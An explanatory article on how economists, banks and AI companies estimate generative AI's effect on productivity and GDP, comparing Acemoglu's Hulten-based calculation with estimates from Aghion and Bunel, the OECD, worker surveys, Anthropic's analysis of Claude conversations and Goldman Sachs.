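# Estimates of generative AI's effect on productivity and GDP

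## How savings on tasks become an economy-wide figure

Since 2023, economists, banks and consultancies have published widely differing estimates of how much generative AI will add to economic output. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects less than 0.1 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year over a decade, while Goldman Sachs in 2023 expected about 1.5 points. Some of the gap reflects different views of what the technology can do, but much of it comes from how estimators add up savings on individual tasks and which unit they use to report the result.

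### Productivity, GDP and the unit of the answer

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the final goods and services a country produces in a year. Labour productivity is output per hour worked. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output relative to labour and capital combined, so it rises only when the same people with the same equipment produce more. A bakery that buys a second oven may bake more loaves per hour worked without any rise in TFP, because it now has more capital. If the baker instead gets more loaves out of the old oven in the same hours, both labour productivity and TFP rise.

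The period an estimate covers matters as much as what it measures. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) estimates that AI will raise TFP by no more than 0.66% in total over ten years, or about 0.066 percentage points of extra growth a year. An annual gain of 0.66 points would compound to about 6.8% over the same period, roughly ten times as much. Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), a blog post on the paper's first draft, warns against confusing the two and adds that the annual reading would have been a plausible estimate.

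### Hulten's theorem

Acemoglu's method is based on a result that the economist Charles Hulten proved in 1978. Suppose an economy has an output of 100 and spends 5 of it on bookkeeping. If AI cuts the cost of bookkeeping by 10%, it frees 0.5 worth of labour and equipment for other uses. In a competitive economy, firms have already allocated labour and equipment so that an extra hour of work or an extra machine earns the same in every task. The freed 0.5 therefore adds about 0.5 to output wherever it is used. Output rises by about 0.5% with no increase in inputs, so TFP also rises by about 0.5%.

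There is a further effect, because cheaper bookkeeping leads firms to use more of it. Suppose they use 4% more, or 0.2 worth. The benefit on that extra amount runs from 10% on the first unit down to nothing on the last, so it averages 5%, and 5% of 0.2 is 0.01. This is fifty times smaller than the direct saving. It is the product of two small numbers, the fall in cost and the shift in use, and economists call such effects second-order. For small enough savings one can drop them. Adding up what is left over all tasks gives Hulten's theorem:

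rise in TFP ≈ (share of task 1 × cost saving on task 1) + (share of task 2 × cost saving on task 2) + …

The economy-wide saving is the sum of the savings on each task, weighted by the task's share of GDP. This equals the share of the economy that AI affects multiplied by the average cost saving there. The calculation doesn't require knowing how the tasks depend on one another.

### Acemoglu's calculation

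Acemoglu calculates the affected share from two papers. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou et al., 2023) rated the tasks in American occupations by whether a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, could at least halve the time they take. From these ratings, Acemoglu estimates that about 20% of work, by value, is exposed to AI. Firms won't use AI for all of that work, however. *Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg et al., 2024) estimated that automation would pay for itself in 23% of exposed work, so the affected share is 23% of 20%, or 4.6%.

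Svanberg's group studied only computer vision, software that interprets images. Applying their fraction to language models is a large step, because a firm has to adapt a vision system to each job, whereas one chatbot subscription covers many jobs. Using the fraction also lowers the final figure considerably. If AI paid for itself in all exposed work, the ten-year gain would be about 2.9%.

The saving per task comes from two early studies. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave professionals short writing assignments, and those with access to ChatGPT finished in about 40% less time. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed customer-support agents as their employer introduced an AI assistant, and found that agents with the tool resolved about 14% more problems an hour. Acemoglu takes the average, 27%, as the saving on labour. (Strictly, 14% more output an hour is a saving of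 about 12% on each problem, so the average is a little generous.) Tasks use capital as well as labour, and labour makes up only 53.5% of the cost of the exposed ones, so the saving on total cost is smaller. The whole calculation fits on three lines:

- share of the economy affected: 0.20 × 0.23 = 0.046
- average cost saving: 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.144
- rise in TFP over ten years: 0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066, or 0.66%

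Acemoglu summarized the calculation for a general audience in Fortune's *MIT economist markets overestimated AI driven productivity gains* (August 2024). He multiplied 4.6% of tasks by a gain of about 14% to get 0.66%. That 14% is the product on the second line and is easily confused with the customer-support result, which happens to match it.

Acemoglu doubts that the early studies are typical. Drafting a press release or answering a customer is easy to learn and easy to judge, but much other work depends on context and has no objective measure of success from which a system could learn. He therefore assigns a smaller saving to the hard part of the affected work, which lowers the total by a fifth, to 0.53%. A cut of that size would result if a little over a quarter of the work were hard and yielded a quarter of the saving assumed for the rest.

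Readers will also see the figures 0.71% and 0.55%, which are the same two results from the first draft, published in April 2024. Acemoglu later revised them, but people still quote commentary from that month.

The estimate is small because of the inputs used in the formula. With different inputs, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel get about 0.7 percentage points a year, roughly ten times as much.

### From TFP to GDP

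A rise in TFP makes each machine and building earn more, so firms buy more of them. This increase in capital per worker, called capital deepening, raises GDP beyond the gain from TFP alone. If capital receives 43% of income, as Acemoglu assumes, and firms invest until capital has grown in step with output, each 1% of extra output brings 1% of extra capital. That capital adds a further 0.43% to output, which brings more capital, and so on. The series 1 + 0.43 + 0.43² + … adds up to 1/(1 − 0.43), or about 1.75. Acemoglu's TFP gains of 0.53% and 0.66% therefore become GDP gains of 0.93% and 1.16% over the decade. With a larger investment response, he gets a GDP gain of up to about 1.56%.

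If hours worked stay the same, labour productivity rises by as much as GDP. A bank's forecast of labour productivity growth should therefore be compared with roughly 0.12 percentage points a year, not 0.066. This correction cuts the disagreement nearly in half, but it remains very large.

### Large savings, and tasks that depend on each other

Hulten's theorem is exact only for vanishingly small savings. In the bookkeeping example, if AI halves the cost and firms use 30% more bookkeeping as a result, the direct saving is 2.5. The extra use, with an average net benefit of 25% of the original cost, adds 0.375. That is 15% of the direct saving, which is too much to ignore. Estimating the effect of big savings on big parts of the economy therefore requires knowing how the tasks fit together.

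Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution (σ), which measures how far buyers shift towards a task when its relative price falls. At σ = 1, they shift just enough to keep the task's share of spending constant. Below 1, they shift less because the tasks are complements. A hospital, for example, cannot make up for missing nurses with more diagnoses. In the extreme case, the scarcest task limits total output, and economists call such a task a "weak link".

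Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, work out what happens if machines become infinitely productive at tasks with a share s of GDP and nothing else changes. Output then rises by the factor

(1/(1 − s)) to the power σ/(1 − σ).

Software makes up about 2% of American GDP. Infinitely productive software would raise GDP by about 2% if σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 0.5, and by less than 1% if σ is 0.3, the value that Jones and Tonetti prefer. They also consider cognitive work that a person could do remotely at a computer, which they count as a third of GDP. Infinite productivity in that work would raise GDP by 18% if σ is 0.3 and by 50% if σ is 0.5. It would more than triple GDP if σ is 0.75. The result therefore depends heavily on σ, which nobody observes directly. Jones and Tonetti rely on studies that estimate the elasticity of substitution between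 capital and labour as a whole at about 0.3 to 0.7, and they argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower.

The 18% gain at σ = 0.3 assumes that nothing else changes, which leaves the people whose work AI has taken over with nothing to do. If they moved to the remaining two-thirds of tasks and did them as well as the people already there, the gain would be about 78%. Hulten's theorem, which multiplies a third of the economy by a saving of 100%, would give 33%. The theorem is not a guide for a change this large, and how quickly displaced workers find other useful work becomes a central input to the estimate.

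Complementarity between tasks also makes losses larger than gains. Neely (2026), in *Automation gains are bounded. Automation failures are not*, reports an example from *Past Automation and Future AI*, which the National Bureau of Economic Research issued on 23 November 2026. A tenfold rise in productivity at tasks worth 1% of GDP adds less than 1% to output, while a tenfold fall at the same tasks initially cuts output by 68%. The loss depends heavily on σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If no labour or capital moves to the affected tasks, the standard formula gives a fall of 68% at σ = 0.2, but 39% at σ = 0.3, the value in the March draft.

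### New products and science

Acemoglu distinguishes four ways AI could raise productivity. It can automate tasks, help workers with tasks they keep, make machines better at tasks they already do, and create new tasks and products. The 0.66% estimate covers the first two. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, starts from this list and examines why the result is so far below what many other academic economists expect.

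The omission of new products is a real gap in the method, because the theorem weights gains by share of GDP and new products have no share yet. Acemoglu responds that some new tasks will do harm. For example, spending on the design of manipulative online algorithms counts toward GDP, although it may leave people worse off. This is a fair point about welfare, but it doesn't show that GDP will rise by less.

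The omission of science matters more. Research takes up only a few percent of GDP, so faster research adds very little to Hulten's product, but a discovery can raise productivity for decades in every task that uses it. Acemoglu leaves out AI-assisted science because he thinks it unlikely to matter within ten years, which is his judgement rather than a result of the calculation. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) argue in *Explosive growth from AI automation* that broad automation, including automation of research, could plausibly speed up growth about tenfold, though after considering nine objections, they do not claim high confidence.

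Acemoglu calls 0.66% an upper bound, chiefly because of the hard tasks. In the Fortune article, he says that doctors, for example, could benefit from AI in diagnosis, but only if models become much more reliable than they were in 2024. His bound covers only the two channels he counts, and the reliability argument for it weakens as models improve.

### Why slow tasks hold back growth

A number of economists think this caution would still apply to very capable AI, because of an effect William Baumol observed in the 1960s. Sectors where productivity hardly rises, such as live music, take a growing share of spending as everything else gets cheaper. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) applied this idea to AI and showed that growth can stay steady even under near-complete automation.

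Suppose machines do tasks worth 20% of spending and improve by 20% a year, while people do the rest and improve by 1%. Hulten's theorem holds for each small step, so productivity initially grows by 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 1, or 4.8% a year. But the machines' tasks keep getting cheaper, and with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.3, buyers don't increase their use of them enough to offset the lower prices. The machines' share of spending therefore falls to 5% in about thirteen years. Productivity growth is then just under 2% a year, even though the machines are still improving by 20% a year.

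Something like this has happened with computers. Jones and Tonetti find that the share of American business income going to information technology fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% recently, even as computing power grew enormously. Jones, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), notes that a desk today holds roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s. People's productivity has not risen nearly that much. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) illustrates why with matrix inversion, which a computer does very quickly, though a person must still decide which matrix to invert.

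Shifting more tasks from people to machines offsets the drag. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if this shift had stopped in 1950, American business would have lost at least 87% of its TFP growth since. The estimate is fragile because it relies on ChatGPT's classification of which tasks machines had taken over in each decade. From that classification, they infer that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If the true pace of automation was half what the classification implies, that minimum lead shrinks to 0.1 points.

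They then run the model forward, with AI speeding up research as well as production. If machines keep improving at the pace of business as a whole, incomes in 2060 are only 13% above the old trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and comes close to 10% by 2040. It then explodes before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. These figures come from the March draft and may change, according to its title page. By July, Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) quoted 13% growth for 2040 in the fast case. Jones, who is on leave from Stanford, has been a paid employee of the AI company Anthropic since 30 June 2026, according to a note in *AI与我们的经济未来* (2026), a Chinese translation of his essay.

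Critics mostly accept that weak links exist but dispute how long they last. Bayesian Investor expects automation to come earlier than Jones allows, and therefore expects growth of at least 30% by 2040. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, also attributes most of the disagreement to the weight that economists give to bottlenecks. Some models support the critics. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a survey of this literature, cites a model by Davidson and colleagues in which runaway growth is possible despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. In Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, growth accelerates massively within five simulated years, well before full automation. The default setting corresponds to a σ of about 0.6, and growth usually still accelerates with much tighter bottlenecks. But Epoch AI calls the result far too aggressive to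 be plausible, so it is better evidence of how sensitive such models are than of what will happen.

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) think growth above 10% is extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years, even though they believe an explosion in AI capabilities is already under way. Growth that fast would require several conditions, and the failure of any one would be enough to keep it lower. Automation would have to spread quickly through the whole economy, and automated research would have to produce explosive progress in technology. People would have to keep spending heavily on whatever AI had made cheap, even though much of what they want involves messy jobs, personal contact or scarce physical inputs. There would also have to be buyers for the output, firms willing to invest, and no cyber incidents that destroyed much of the value.

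Moll and Imas's own baseline is growth of 4 to 5% a year, and at 4.7% an economy doubles in 15 years. Growth is usually 2%, so AI would add 2 to 3 points a year, about twenty times what Acemoglu's method gives once converted to GDP. So although Moll and Imas use the argument from slow tasks against forecasts of explosive growth, it does not support a figure as low as 0.66%. They have also bet money that American GDP per head will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033, a threshold far above their baseline.

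## Choosing the inputs: exposure, adoption and time saved

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, use the same formula as Acemoglu but get a result ten times as large, 0.68 percentage points of extra TFP growth a year. The formula multiplies four numbers, so replacing Acemoglu's inputs with theirs one at a time shows how each changes the result. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* lists both sets of inputs and includes a calculator where readers can try their own.

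| Input replaced | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ten-year TFP gain after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.66% |
| Exposure | 20% | 60% | 1.99% |
| Adoption share | 23% | 50% | 4.33% |
| Saving on labour | 27% | 40% | 6.42% |
| Labour share | 53.5% | 57% | 6.84% |

If we replace Acemoglu's inputs with Aghion and Bunel's, the change in exposure triples the result, the change in adoption multiplies it by 2.2 and the change in the saving on labour multiplies it by 1.5, whatever the order of the changes. The labour share adds only 7%, and this difference isn't really a disagreement, because Aghion and Bunel took their 57% from Acemoglu's first draft and he later lowered it.

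### The evidence behind each input

Acemoglu's 20% exposure figure comes from ratings of individual tasks, and a similar study by Gmyrek and colleagues found 18.5% in advanced countries. Aghion and Bunel take their 60% from Pizzinelli and colleagues, who looked at the abilities each occupation requires. That approach classifies whole occupations, so a job in which AI could help with a third of the work may count in full. Aghion and Bunel acknowledge the 60% is not a share of GDP, but assume the GDP share is similar. The 60% is their weakest choice and the one that matters most. With exposure at 20% and their other three inputs unchanged, the ten-year gain would be about 2.3%.

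They have a better case on adoption. Acemoglu's 23% reflects current costs, so using it for a ten-year forecast assumes that costs won't fall. Svanberg's group, who produced the 23%, also calculated that if costs fall by 22% a year, about as fast as computing has been getting cheaper, the profitable share reaches roughly 50% after a decade. If costs fall by 50% a year, it reaches about 80%. Even the slower decline leaves costs at a twelfth of their starting level, so doubling adoption takes a very large fall in costs. Like the 23%, both projections are for computer vision, not language models.

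To estimate labour savings, Acemoglu averages the results of the writing and customer-support experiments. Aghion and Bunel add a third experiment, by Peng and colleagues, which Acemoglu had left out because he considered the task too narrow. In it, programmers with an AI assistant gained 56%. Aghion and Bunel also use a later result from the customer-support study, where the gain grew from 14% in the first month to about 25% after three months. The three results they use average 40%.

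All these experiments date from 2023 or earlier and tested far weaker tools than those of 2026. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) measured how much more people gain from better models. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did typical tasks from their professions, either without AI or with one of 13 models of different ages. Each year of model progress cut the time a task took by about 8%. If that rate applied to Acemoglu's 27%, three years of progress would raise the saving to about 43%, slightly above Aghion and Bunel's figure. This change alone would raise his estimate of the ten-year gain only to about 1.1%.

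The 8% estimate is imprecise and may be too low for current AI systems. Participants gained much less on tasks that involved several steps in other software, but they had only a chat window with limited access to tools. The agents of 2026 can carry out many of these steps themselves. Merali uses Acemoglu's framework and, assuming AI keeps improving, estimates a productivity gain of about 20% over a decade.

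The formula gives 0.07 percentage points a year with the lowest values that Aghion and Bunel consider for every input, and 1.24 with the highest. They call 0.68 their median estimate, but it is the product of their four preferred values, not the median of a probability distribution. They think it may be too low because it leaves out AI's help in producing new ideas. But they warn that the few large firms that control much of the data and computing power could hold growth back by keeping out competitors.

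### The OECD's estimates by industry

Firms may not yet use AI in every task where it would pay for itself. Francesco Filippucci, Peter Gal and Matthias Schief, economists at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), therefore base their adoption rates on how quickly firms took up earlier technologies. In *Miracle or Myth?* (2024), they combine these rates with each industry's exposure to AI and the savings found in experiments. They estimate large gains in finance and software, and small gains in industries that rely on manual work.

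The next step is to add up the gains across industries, which buy from one another. If AI makes software cheaper to produce, a carmaker that buys software saves money even if nothing changes in its own factories. The OECD model includes these savings at each stage of the supply chain, through to the final goods.

It also allows for the Baumol effect, the drag from industries whose productivity grows slowly. Suppose two industries each make up half the economy, and AI raises productivity by 20% in one of them. If buyers keep dividing their spending equally, total output rises by about 9.5%. If buyers instead want the two products in fixed proportions, output still rises by 9.1% as long as workers can move to the slower industry. If workers can't move, output doesn't rise at all, because the slower industry can't produce more. The drag is therefore serious only when buyers won't substitute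 one product for the other and workers can't move. In *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, which covers 65 American industries, Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026) also find that the drag stays small if either demand or workers and capital can adjust enough.

The top of the OECD's range of estimates rose by almost half between 2024 and 2025 and has hardly moved since. The 2024 paper estimated a gain of 0.25 to 0.6 points a year in TFP growth, or 0.4 to 0.9 points in labour productivity growth. In 2025, *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* estimated 0.4 to 1.3 points of labour productivity growth for highly exposed countries such as the United States and Britain. The top of that range is equivalent to a little under 0.9 points of TFP growth at the 2024 paper's ratio between the two measures. The 2026 paper estimates up to 0.9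 points of TFP growth.

The 2025 study updated the adoption paths, an input that strongly affects the results. Its estimates for several other G7 countries are up to 50% smaller, because knowledge-intensive services make up less of their economies and the model assumes slower adoption there.

### Moving all the inputs together

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) show in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* how much the result can change without any single input looking absurd. The paper, which Anthropic published in September through its Anthropic Institute, describes three scenarios for the United States in 2030, measured against an economy without AI.

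| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often AI is used for those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Fall in cost when it is used | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| TFP gain over six years | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| GDP gain by 2030 | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |

The TFP gain in the extreme scenario is 19 times the gain in the modest one, although no input is more than three times as large. The gains build up over six years rather than ten, so comparing them with other estimates requires converting them to annual rates. The MIT Stone Center puts these at 0.12, 0.51 and 2.10 percentage points a year, from the modest scenario to the extreme one.

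The 20%, 30% and 50% for affected tasks roughly span the range in the study behind Acemoglu's 20%, which rated tasks under narrower and broader definitions of what AI can do. The other values for 2030 are assumptions. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios and say they aren't predictions. They also asked 10,980 American adults what they expected of AI and ran the answers through the model. The median result was a GDP gain of 8.6%, close to the substantial scenario. But about 30% of respondents expected AI to save no time even on tasks that suit it, while 49% expected it to at least halve the time.

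All three scenarios start from estimates for mid-2026. At that point AI affected 14% of tasks, judging by how people use Anthropic's model Claude, and people used AI for about 10% of the work within those tasks, or about 1.4% of all work. With the cost savings that the scenarios assume for 2026, the formula gives a TFP gain so far of only 0.25 to 0.4%. Korinek and colleagues call their figure for affected tasks conservative, and workers report using AI much more.

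### Asking workers how much time they save

Bick, Blandin and Deming (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity*, used a representative online survey of Americans aged 18 to 64. They asked everyone who had used generative AI at work in the previous week how many more hours the same work would have taken without it. The possible answers ran from less than one hour to more than four. In November 2024, the average user saved 5.4% of working hours, or about 2.2 hours in a 40-hour week. With non-users counted as saving nothing, the average saving across all workers was 1.4% of working hours.

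From these savings, Bick and colleagues estimated that AI could raise the productivity of the whole workforce by 1.1%. A figure below 1.4% makes sense because extra labour raises output by less than its own percentage when the amount of equipment stays the same. Quality Digest reports a later calculation in which savings of 1.6% of hours implied a productivity gain of up to 1.3% since the release of ChatGPT.

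The savings have since grown to 2.0% of hours in late 2025 and 2.17% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Bick, Blandin and Deming's data series *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*. At the earlier ratio, 2.17% of hours would mean about 1.7% more output per hour. Acemoglu's method gives at most about 1.6% for the whole decade, even with a strong investment response, so either the workers overstate their gains or his estimate is too low.

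The survey also suggests that Acemoglu's figure for time saved is about right, but his figure for use looks too low. Bloomberg Law's *US Workers See AI-Induced Productivity Growth, Fed Survey Shows* (2025) reports that workers were on average 33% more productive in each hour in which they used AI. That is a time saving of 25%, close to Acemoglu's 27%. But he assumes that AI will affect 4.6% of the economy after ten years, and The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that workers already used it in 6.3% of their hours in mid-2026. Hours saved were still about a third of hours of use, so total time saved has grown because people use AI more, not because they report saving more per hour of use.

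AI use still has a lot of room to grow. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), based on the same survey, finds that at least a fifth of workers use AI in more than 80% of occupations, but at least half use it in only 40% of them.

Self-reports are a weak basis for these estimates. Few people know how long a report would have taken them without help, and those who like the tool may overstate its benefits. BMO's *Is the U.S. Productivity Revival Sustainable?* (2026) describes an Atlanta Fed survey of nearly 750 executives, whose perceived productivity gains were larger than the measured ones. Self-reports could also understate the gains, because the top answer on hours saved has no upper limit, so a worker who saved fifteen hours is counted the same as one who saved five. According to ITIF's *Frequent Generative AI Users Report Saving Hours Weekly at Work* (2025), a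 fifth of weekly users reported saving at least four hours.

Even when survey respondents report their time savings accurately, the saved time may not become output. Someone who finishes a memo an hour early may start on the next one or take a longer lunch. Quality Digest notes that some of the saved time turns into leisure at work. If customers don't want more memos, the firm gains nothing until it gives the worker something else to do or cuts the hours it pays for. The survey's productivity figures are therefore best read as what AI could add if firms put all the saved time to use.

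### Estimating savings from conversations with Claude

*Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (Anthropic, 2025) used the company's own model, Claude, to estimate the time saved in 100,000 conversations from its chat service. For each conversation, Claude estimated how long a competent professional would have needed without AI and how long the user had spent with it. By these estimates, the average task would have taken about 90 minutes without AI, and AI cut the time by about 80%.

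To estimate the effect on the whole economy, Anthropic matched the conversations to a standard list of the tasks in each occupation. It measured the gain on each task as the natural logarithm of the ratio of time without AI to time with it. An 80% saving gives a ratio of 5, whose logarithm is about 1.6. Anthropic then weighted each task by its share of the occupation's working time, which Claude also estimated, and by the occupation's share of American wages. Tasks that didn't appear in the conversations counted as having no gain. The total came to 1.8 percentage points of labour productivity growth a year for ten years, or about 1.1 points of TFP growth. Anthropic says this is not a forecast, because it assumes that everyone will use AI for these tasks within ten years and that the models will not improve.

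Anthropic's result is high because it assumes full adoption and a large gain per task, not because exposure is high. If the average saving is 80%, a total of 1.8 points a year means that the tasks make up only about 11% of wages, compared with Acemoglu's 20% for exposure. But Acemoglu counts only 23% of exposed work as adopted, and his gain per task is 0.27, about a sixth of Anthropic's 1.6. Part of that difference comes from Anthropic's use of a logarithm, which allows for firms doing more of a task once it becomes cheaper.

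The weak point is that Claude was told to allow for checking and follow-up work but could see only the conversation. If a task takes 90 minutes without AI and 18 minutes with it, the saving is 80%. If the user then spends another 27 minutes correcting the result, the saving falls to 50%. If that were typical, the estimate would drop from 1.8 points a year to about 0.8.

Controlled trials suggest that the problem is serious. Anthropic lists trials with savings of 56%, 40%, 26% and 14%, and others in which AI slowed people down, although most of the trials tested older models. Korinek and colleagues set the gain per task for 2026 at only about a quarter of Claude's estimate. One of those colleagues, Peter McCrory, also co-wrote the conversation study.

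Anthropic tested Claude's estimates of task length on 1,000 software tasks for which developers had recorded the hours they spent. Claude ranked the tasks by length almost as well as the developers' own forecasts had, with a correlation of 0.44 compared with 0.50. It tended to overestimate how long short tasks take, which makes the savings on them look too large. The test covered only software, and it didn't check the estimates of time spent with AI, on which the savings equally depend.

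The conversations are also a selected sample. People bring Claude the work they expect it to do well, and Anthropic applies the time saved to every instance of the same task across the economy. A lawyer may ask for help with a routine contract and write the difficult one alone, but Anthropic counts both as sped up equally. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 Report* (2026) finds that experienced users attempt more valuable tasks and succeed more often. If they do so because they have learned to use the tool, later users may catch up. But if people with suitable work started earlier, the average gain will fall as use spreads.

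In January 2026, Anthropic adjusted its estimate for Claude's failures by multiplying the gain on each task by Claude's success rate on that task. This lowered the estimate from 1.8 percentage points a year to 1.2 for the chat service and 1.0 for businesses that connect their own software to Claude. These estimates may still be too high, because Anthropic counted a failure as saving no time, although someone who tries Claude, gives up and starts again has lost time.

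Anthropic also allowed for bottlenecks among the tasks within a job. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and the correction for failures, the estimates fall to 0.8 and 0.6 points.

The minimum number of conversations required to count a task is a less visible choice, but it matters even more. The January analysis used a million conversations, which included many more rare tasks. Counting all of them would have raised the estimate to about 5 percentage points a year, before any correction for failures. Anthropic counted only tasks with at least 200 conversations, and chose that threshold because it reproduced the earlier estimate of 1.8. The larger sample therefore doesn't independently confirm that figure.

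BMO points out that Anthropic has an interest in optimistic estimates. Anthropic published its instructions to Claude, the corrections that lowered its figure and the effect of the threshold, so outsiders can see most of its choices. But they can't read the private conversations, so they can't check how long the work really took.

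## Reading the headline figures of banks, consultancies and public institutions

Most people meet these estimates as a single number in a news story, such as $7 trillion or 1.5% a year, without the inputs behind it. Five questions help to place such a number:

1. Is it a level or a growth rate? As a level, a gain of 7% is a one-time rise in output. As a growth rate, it would double the economy in about ten years.
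2. Over what period? A total gain of 7% adds about 0.7 percentage points a year if it arrives over one decade, and half that over two.
3. For which economy? Rich countries have more office work, so American figures tend to be higher than global ones.
4. Does it cover generative AI or all automation? Some totals include robots and older kinds of machine learning.
5. Is it a forecast or a potential? A forecast allows for how many firms will be using AI by a given date. A potential assumes that they already are.

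### Goldman Sachs: from exposed jobs to 7% of global GDP

In *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth* (Goldman Sachs, March 2023), Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues start from a database of the tasks in more than 900 American occupations. They judge that generative AI could do 13 of the database's 39 types of work activity, including processing information and scheduling. They assume it can handle tasks up to a difficulty of 4 on a seven-point scale, which includes working out the interest cost of financing a new building but excludes analysing the cost of medical care at every American hospital. They count jobs that involve a lot of physical or outdoor work as unexposed.

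On these assumptions, AI could do some of the work in about two-thirds of occupations, but usually only a quarter to a half of the workload. Across all jobs, it could do about 25% of the work. The share ranges from 46% in office administration to 1% in the cleaning and upkeep of buildings and grounds. The 25% figure is a better measure of how much work AI could take over than the more eye-catching two-thirds.

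Hatzius and colleagues then divide workers into three groups. They assume that AI replaces the 7% of workers whose jobs it could do at least half of, that another 63% keep their jobs and become more productive, and that 30% see no change. For the 63%, they rely on studies of firms that adopted earlier kinds of AI, most of which found that output per worker grew 2 to 3 percentage points a year faster. This evidence is weak, because the technology was different and firms that adopt early may have been growing faster anyway.

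They assume that most of the 7% of workers whose work AI takes over find new jobs that are only slightly less productive. Suppose 100 workers each produce 1 unit and AI takes over the work of 7 of them. If those 7 stay unemployed, the other 93 produce the same 100 units, so labour productivity rises by 7.5% but GDP doesn't rise. If the 7 find jobs in which each produces 0.9 units, output rises to 106.3, so GDP and labour productivity both rise by 6.3%. The GDP gain from this group therefore comes entirely from re-employment, even though re-employment slightly lowers the productivity gain.

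The historical evidence for re-employment is mixed. Hatzius and colleagues cite research by David Autor and coauthors finding that 60% of workers today are in occupations that did not exist in 1940. They also cite work by Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo suggesting that, since the 1980s, technology has displaced workers faster than it has created new roles.

Together, these steps give an estimate of 1.5 extra percentage points of annual labour productivity growth for ten years, which would double the recent American rate. The ten years begin only when about half of businesses have adopted generative AI. In a table of forecasts, the asset manager Pictet lists the estimate as running to 2033, as if the ten years had started on publication.

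The result depends heavily on how capable AI becomes. The gain falls to 0.3 percentage points a year if AI can manage only very easy tasks, such as skimming a short article for its main point, and rises to 2.9 if it can handle the hospital analysis. If adoption takes 20 years, the baseline gain halves. If AI displaces nobody, the gain is still 1.2 points, because most of the baseline gain comes from people who keep their jobs.

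Hatzius and colleagues estimate that AI could do 18% of work globally and add 1.4 points a year to productivity growth in the countries they cover. They say this could raise annual global GDP by 7%, or almost $7 trillion, over ten years. But 1.4 points a year compounds to about 15% over a decade, and they don't explain the difference. The 7% is therefore best treated as a rough order of magnitude. It was also an estimate of potential, not a forecast, since the bank considered AI's effects too uncertain to include in its baseline forecasts at that time.

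### Goldman's debate with its critics

In June 2024, Goldman published *Gen AI* (Nathan and Grimberg, 2024), a debate about whether roughly $1 trillion of planned spending on AI would pay off. The participants included two sceptics, Acemoglu and Goldman's head of equity research, Jim Covello, as well as several of the bank's optimists.

Acemoglu said the disagreement was mostly about timing, since he expected most of the effects on research and new products to come after the first ten years. Until then, AI would mainly speed up purely mental tasks, while transport, manufacturing and mining would change little. He also doubted that more data and computing power would bring quick improvement. More text from Reddit, for example, might make a chatbot better at informal conversation without helping a customer-service agent fix someone's video service. Later evidence counts against this doubt.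 *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) note on a workshop held in December 2025, describes technological progress as faster than expected. It also describes adoption as still uneven, which supports Acemoglu's argument about timing.

Covello argued that AI was an expensive replacement for cheap labour, whereas the internet had saved money from the start by, for example, letting Amazon sell books without paying for shops. His team found that AI updated their company models faster than people did, but at six times the cost. He didn't expect prices to fall far while Nvidia had no real competitor in AI chips. Barhoumi and colleagues report that the price of using certain frontier models has fallen by more than 99%, which undercuts this part of his argument, although the cost of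 a finished task also depends on how much computing it takes.

Covello also argued that firms wouldn't keep the savings, because their competitors would buy the same tools and prices would fall. That gives investors a reason to worry, but it doesn't reduce the GDP gain, because the economy still produces more from the same inputs when the savings go to customers.

Kash Rangan, who covers software companies for Goldman, replied that new computing technologies always start with infrastructure and that useful applications come last. He pointed out that within three years, buyers could match a $64,000 server from 1997 for a fiftieth of the price. Eric Sheridan, who covers internet companies, said that spending relative to revenue was not unusually high by the standards of earlier investment cycles. Both admitted that nobody had yet found AI's "killer application", and Sheridan said he would worry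 more if large consumer applications didn't appear within 6 to 18 months.

Joseph Briggs, a co-author of the 2023 estimate, broke down the gap between Acemoglu's figure and Goldman's:

| Step | Effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Acemoglu's gain in TFP | 0.5 |
| More work exposed to AI | +0.3 |
| Firms automate all exposed work, not just 23% of it | +4.3 |
| Larger cost savings | +0.9 |
| More output from workers who keep their jobs | +0.8 |
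| Displaced workers move to new jobs and tasks | +2.4 |
| **Goldman's gain in TFP** | **9.2** |
| Capital deepening | +6 |
| **Goldman's gain in GDP** | **15** |

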